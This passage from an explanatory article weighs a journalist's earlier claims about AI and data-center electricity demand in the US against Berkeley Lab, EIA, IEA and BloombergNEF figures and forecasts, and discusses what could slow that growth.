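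Meyer suggested that electricity prices might stay stable if the forecast demand disappears, but that holds only if it disappears before utilities and grid operators commit money to serve it. If a utility has already built a plant for a data center that never opens, it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

Real growth in demand can lower electricity prices. Rhodium found that, nationally, load growth has been associated with lower prices. Jenkins explained that roughly half of a retail bill pays for fixed costs such as power lines, so each unit costs less if customers use more electricity without needing new lines. Growth becomes a problem when it raises peak demand, because utilities then have to build new infrastructure.

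The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* shows that between 2019 and 2025, electricity prices rose sharply in California, Maine and Maryland but fell in real terms in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada. It also lists wildfires, storms, gas prices and the replacement of old equipment among the causes, so demand explains only part of the pattern.

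Heatmap reported that electricity prices nationally had risen by more than 6% in a year, while prices overall rose by 2.4%. But the spike Meyer feared had not happened by the summer of 2026. Average household bills rose by 2.7% in the first eight months of that year, or about $4 a month, about the same pace as in 2024 and 2025.

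## Measured electricity use and Meyer's later view

By November 2026 Meyer had largely given up his early doubts. Introducing a Shift Key episode on Heatmap's website, he recalled the skepticism he had taken from the Koomey interview and added that AI and its energy use have since "exploded onto the American economy". He cited figures from the International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*, which forecasts that computing's energy demand will double worldwide by 2030, with AI data centers driving 75% of the increase. These figures are weak support for his claim because they forecast global demand, while he was describing what had already happened in the United States.

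Meyer had explained in February why such a claim might be hard to check. In the Freed interview that Heatmap transcribed, he said that because so many data centers were building their own gas plants, "we might not see their electricity demand in grid statistics". He expected the demand to appear first in gas figures. Freed agreed, saying that nobody reports the output of a fully private plant. Counting the computers avoids this problem because they use electricity whether it comes from the grid or a private plant.

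### Berkeley Lab's estimates

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes such a count for the Department of Energy. In the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that US data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, with little growth since about 2010. Use then rose to 76 TWh in 2018, or 1.9% of US electricity, and to 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4%. Growth averaged 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. Koomey is one of the report's ten authors, so it seems unlikely to be alarmist.

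The lab estimates electricity use from the bottom up, as researchers in this field usually do. It counts servers by adding each year's shipments to those already in use and subtracting the ones old enough to retire. If an AI server draws 2 kilowatts on average, roughly the lab's figure for a four-chip server later this decade, a million of them would use about 20 TWh a year including cooling, or half a percent of the country's electricity.

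This method isn't vulnerable to the double counting that worried Meyer in 2025, because a company can install a server in only one place.

Still, the results are estimates rather than meter readings, and the average power draw is especially uncertain. Servers that answer users' questions sit partly idle outside busy hours. In 2024 the lab assumed that these servers worked at 40% of their capacity. Industry experts called that too high, and the lab now uses a figure that reaches only 20% by 2030. It assumes that an idle AI server draws a fifth of its rated power, so one working at 20% of capacity would average at most 36% of its rated power. That is below even the 50% that Koomey had suggested to Meyer, though servers that train AI models work much harder. If servers instead worked at 30% of capacity and drew 30% of their rated power when idle, data centers would use about 20% more electricity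 in 2030 than in the lab's main projection.

In the lab's newest report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, up 14% from 2023. They also lowered the figures for earlier years slightly, partly because newer data showed fewer AI chip shipments in 2023 and 2024. In their main projection, use grows another 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh. The chip data ended in the third quarter of 2025, so the 2025 figure is partly a projection and the 2026 figure is entirely one.

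### Total US electricity use

The national totals are more certain. The EIA put US electricity use at a record 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that use grew by 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. According to a 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, use had risen by more than 4% since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, more than in the previous 15 years combined.

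Growth in 2026 has been faster than the government expected. In January, EIA (2026) forecast that electricity use would rise 1% that year. By November, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) estimated that power-sector generation would rise 2.7%, to almost 4,390 TWh. Generation differs slightly from use because some electricity is lost on the way to customers, but the two usually move together. The agency expects generation to grow only 1.2% in 2027.

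Weather, as well as data centers, raised electricity demand from 2024 to 2026. The IEA cites summer heat in 2024 and a cold winter in 2025, and the EIA attributes the 2026 increase to commercial demand and a hot summer. Some of the growth may therefore not last.

Combining these totals with Berkeley Lab's figures gives a rough idea of how much of the growth came from data centers.

| Year | Growth in total electricity | Growth in data center use | Data centers' share of growth |
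|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 112 TWh | about 24 TWh | about a fifth |
| 2025 | about 86 TWh | about 42 TWh, partly projected | about half |
| 2026 | about 115 TWh, from generation | about 68 TWh, projected | about 60% |

The shares are imprecise because they combine separate sources, and a milder summer would have made the 2024 and 2026 shares larger. Even with a wide margin of error, data centers went from a small part of the growth to a large part in two years.

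### Why published shares differ

Published figures for data centers' share of US electricity range from about 2% to about 7%, mostly because they cover different things.

The lowest estimate covers only hyperscale sites. Aldern (2026), in *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*, reported on a Harvard-led study that estimated that these sites use about 2% of US electricity. In at least four states, they account for 10% or more of the electricity sold. The study leaves out smaller data centers, including the server rooms that many companies still run themselves.

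The broader figures cover data centers of any size and for any kind of computing. James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that BloombergNEF's estimate for 2026 is 5.9%. Berkeley Lab's projection for the same year works out to about 7%, but it excludes cryptocurrency mining, which the EIA mentions alongside AI in explaining the growth in demand.

AI alone uses "only a few percent", according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). This figure can't simply be added to the hyperscale figure or subtracted from it, because hyperscale sites also store photos and run ordinary business software, and some AI chips are in data centers that AI companies rent from smaller operators.

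Goldman Sachs instead measures data centers against peak summer demand, putting them at 4.1%, or 31 GW, in 2025. If they drew 31 GW all year, they would use about 272 TWh, or 6.5% of the year's electricity. A steady load is a larger share of annual use than of peak demand because other customers use much less electricity at night and in mild weather.

### Newer forecasts

BloombergNEF raised its 2035 forecast for data-center power demand from 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December, and then to 194 GW in July 2026. Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) described the 106 GW forecast as fairly conservative compared with those from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and others, while Utility Dive called it one of the more aggressive estimates to date.

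The 194 GW figure is installed capacity, and the average load would be lower. According to Heatmap, data centers would use 12% of US electricity in 2030 and 20% in 2035.

The main forecast starts from a list of data center projects and estimates when each will open. According to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), the biggest reason for the latest increase was that developers had announced another 101 GW of projects since December. Meyer distrusted this kind of evidence in 2025. Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest projects, totaling 87 GW. So the higher forecast may partly reflect speculation, and it doesn't show that the speculation has gone away.

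But BloombergNEF's forecasts have also been too low. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reports that installed capacity passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% more than the firm had forecast.

The firm's second model estimates how much data center capacity expected sales of AI chips would require. It projects 325 GW of new capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. The US figure is an upper limit on capacity added for AI since 2023 and assumes no delays from power shortages or other obstacles. It is higher than the 194 GW forecast for 2035 because that forecast allows for those obstacles, even though it covers all data centers, old and new. BloombergNEF puts the gap between the models at 63 GW in 2033, so its main forecast includes about 144 GW of additions by then.

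The main forecast for 2030 is a better check on the utilities' forecasts. In it, data centers reach 118 GW, about 71 GW more than at the end of 2025. That increase is close to the 65 GW of new load that independent analysts expected in the Grid Strategies comparison and well below the utilities' 90 GW. Even after raising its forecast by half, BloombergNEF still expected less growth than the utilities did.

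The IEA is much more cautious, expecting US electricity use to grow by close to 2% a year through 2030. That would add more than 420 TWh, about half of it from data centers. Berkeley Lab's main projection is that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, about 415 TWh more than in 2025. The lab therefore expects data centers alone to add about as much as the IEA expects for the whole country. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between their projection and an earlier IEA one to different assumptions about chip shipments. Their range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh.

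Berkeley Lab, working from chips, and BloombergNEF, working mainly from building projects, both forecast that data centers will use about 12% of US electricity in 2030. Freed told Meyer that almost all the demand for large-scale computing comes from six companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they cut their plans, chip orders and construction would fall together, so the agreement between the two forecasts is less reassuring than it looks.

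### What could hold growth below the forecasts

The grid may be the tightest limit. BloombergNEF estimates that US grids have never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year, while its forecast for 2030 would require connecting about 14 GW a year. At the record pace, developers would have to build 48 GW of gas plants on site by 2035. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that it may pay to keep running these plants even after a grid connection becomes available, in which case some of the load in utility forecasts would never reach the grid.

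Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. Meyer said in February that more than half of respondents in a Heatmap poll would oppose one in their community. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which gives regulators up to a year to write new rules, according to Latitude Media. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) also lists energy supply and weak business fundamentals among the industry's problems.

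Delay alone could make the forecasts for 2030 too high. BloombergNEF estimates that the largest technology companies take 5.3 years to plan and build a data center, and that other developers take 8.4. A project started in 2026 by one of the slower developers would open around 2034. Operators then have to install and test the computers. Freed said the old rule of thumb was 50 megawatts every 90 days, a rate at which a 1-gigawatt campus would take about five years to fill, though the pace has since increased.

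A shortage of AI chips now looks less likely. In 2025 Utility Dive reported a finding that US projections for 2030 would require 90% of the world's chip supply. BloombergNEF has since found that chipmakers are building more than enough capacity. Freed's concerns about electricians, transformers and circuit breakers still apply.

Financing could change the outlook fastest. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for much of their construction themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside investors, and Freed noted that neither had a public credit rating. He also said investors had begun asking harder questions about risk, and that sovereign wealth funds, which want steady returns, don't usually put billions into projects with no customer. He still expected the industry to find enough money to keep going through at least 2030.

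Peak demand could also fall short of forecasts even if annual use does not. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, with all the cuts at peak times. Google has shown that it can shift computing away from those times. Freed thought most companies would find it easier to install batteries.

### How Meyer's judgments hold up

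Meyer's narrowest claim in 2024 was that there was little evidence of AI in particular driving the surge in demand. That was reasonable, because data centers of all kinds accounted for only about a fifth of that year's growth, and AI for only part of that. Koomey was also right that data center electricity use would not triple in a year; it rose 14% in 2024.

But the broader expectation that efficiency might again absorb the growth was wrong, and had been for several years. Data centers' share of US electricity more than doubled between 2018 and 2023. When Meyer suggested that computing's share was about what it had been in the late 1990s, a rapid rise was already under way. Berkeley Lab did not publish its 2023 figure until December 2024, so he could not have used it that spring. Still, in the lab's series, data center demand stopped being flat in 2017, years before ChatGPT.

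Meyer's 2025 view has been more accurate. The 1.7% annual growth he cited from the EIA was too low for 2025 and probably for 2026, but it was much closer than the 5.7% a year in the planners' forecasts. One or two years of data aren't enough to judge a five-year forecast, especially since many of the largest data centers will open near the end of that period.

Meyer also said that data centers would account for 30% to 40% of the coming growth. They accounted for roughly a third of growth in 2024 and 2025 combined. Under Berkeley Lab's projection, they would also account for a third from 2024 to 2030, but only if other customers add 926 TWh, as forecasts from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the grid's reliability, imply. That is more than twice the growth the IEA expects from all customers. If other demand grows more slowly, data centers will probably account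 for half or more of the growth, as they seem to have done in 2026.

Some direct evidence supports his suspicion of speculative projects. When the utility AEP Ohio tightened its requirements for data center developers in 2025, its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to the Bulletin. The drop shows how many requests were not serious, but not how many of them the utility had counted in its forecast. Around 2030, the national forecast of 90 GW of new data center load can be compared with what utilities actually serve.

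It will take longer to judge Meyer's 2024 warning that utilities would build too much of the wrong kind of power. Higher demand makes new gas plants less likely to sit idle, but it doesn't mean they were a better choice than batteries, power lines or flexible customers.
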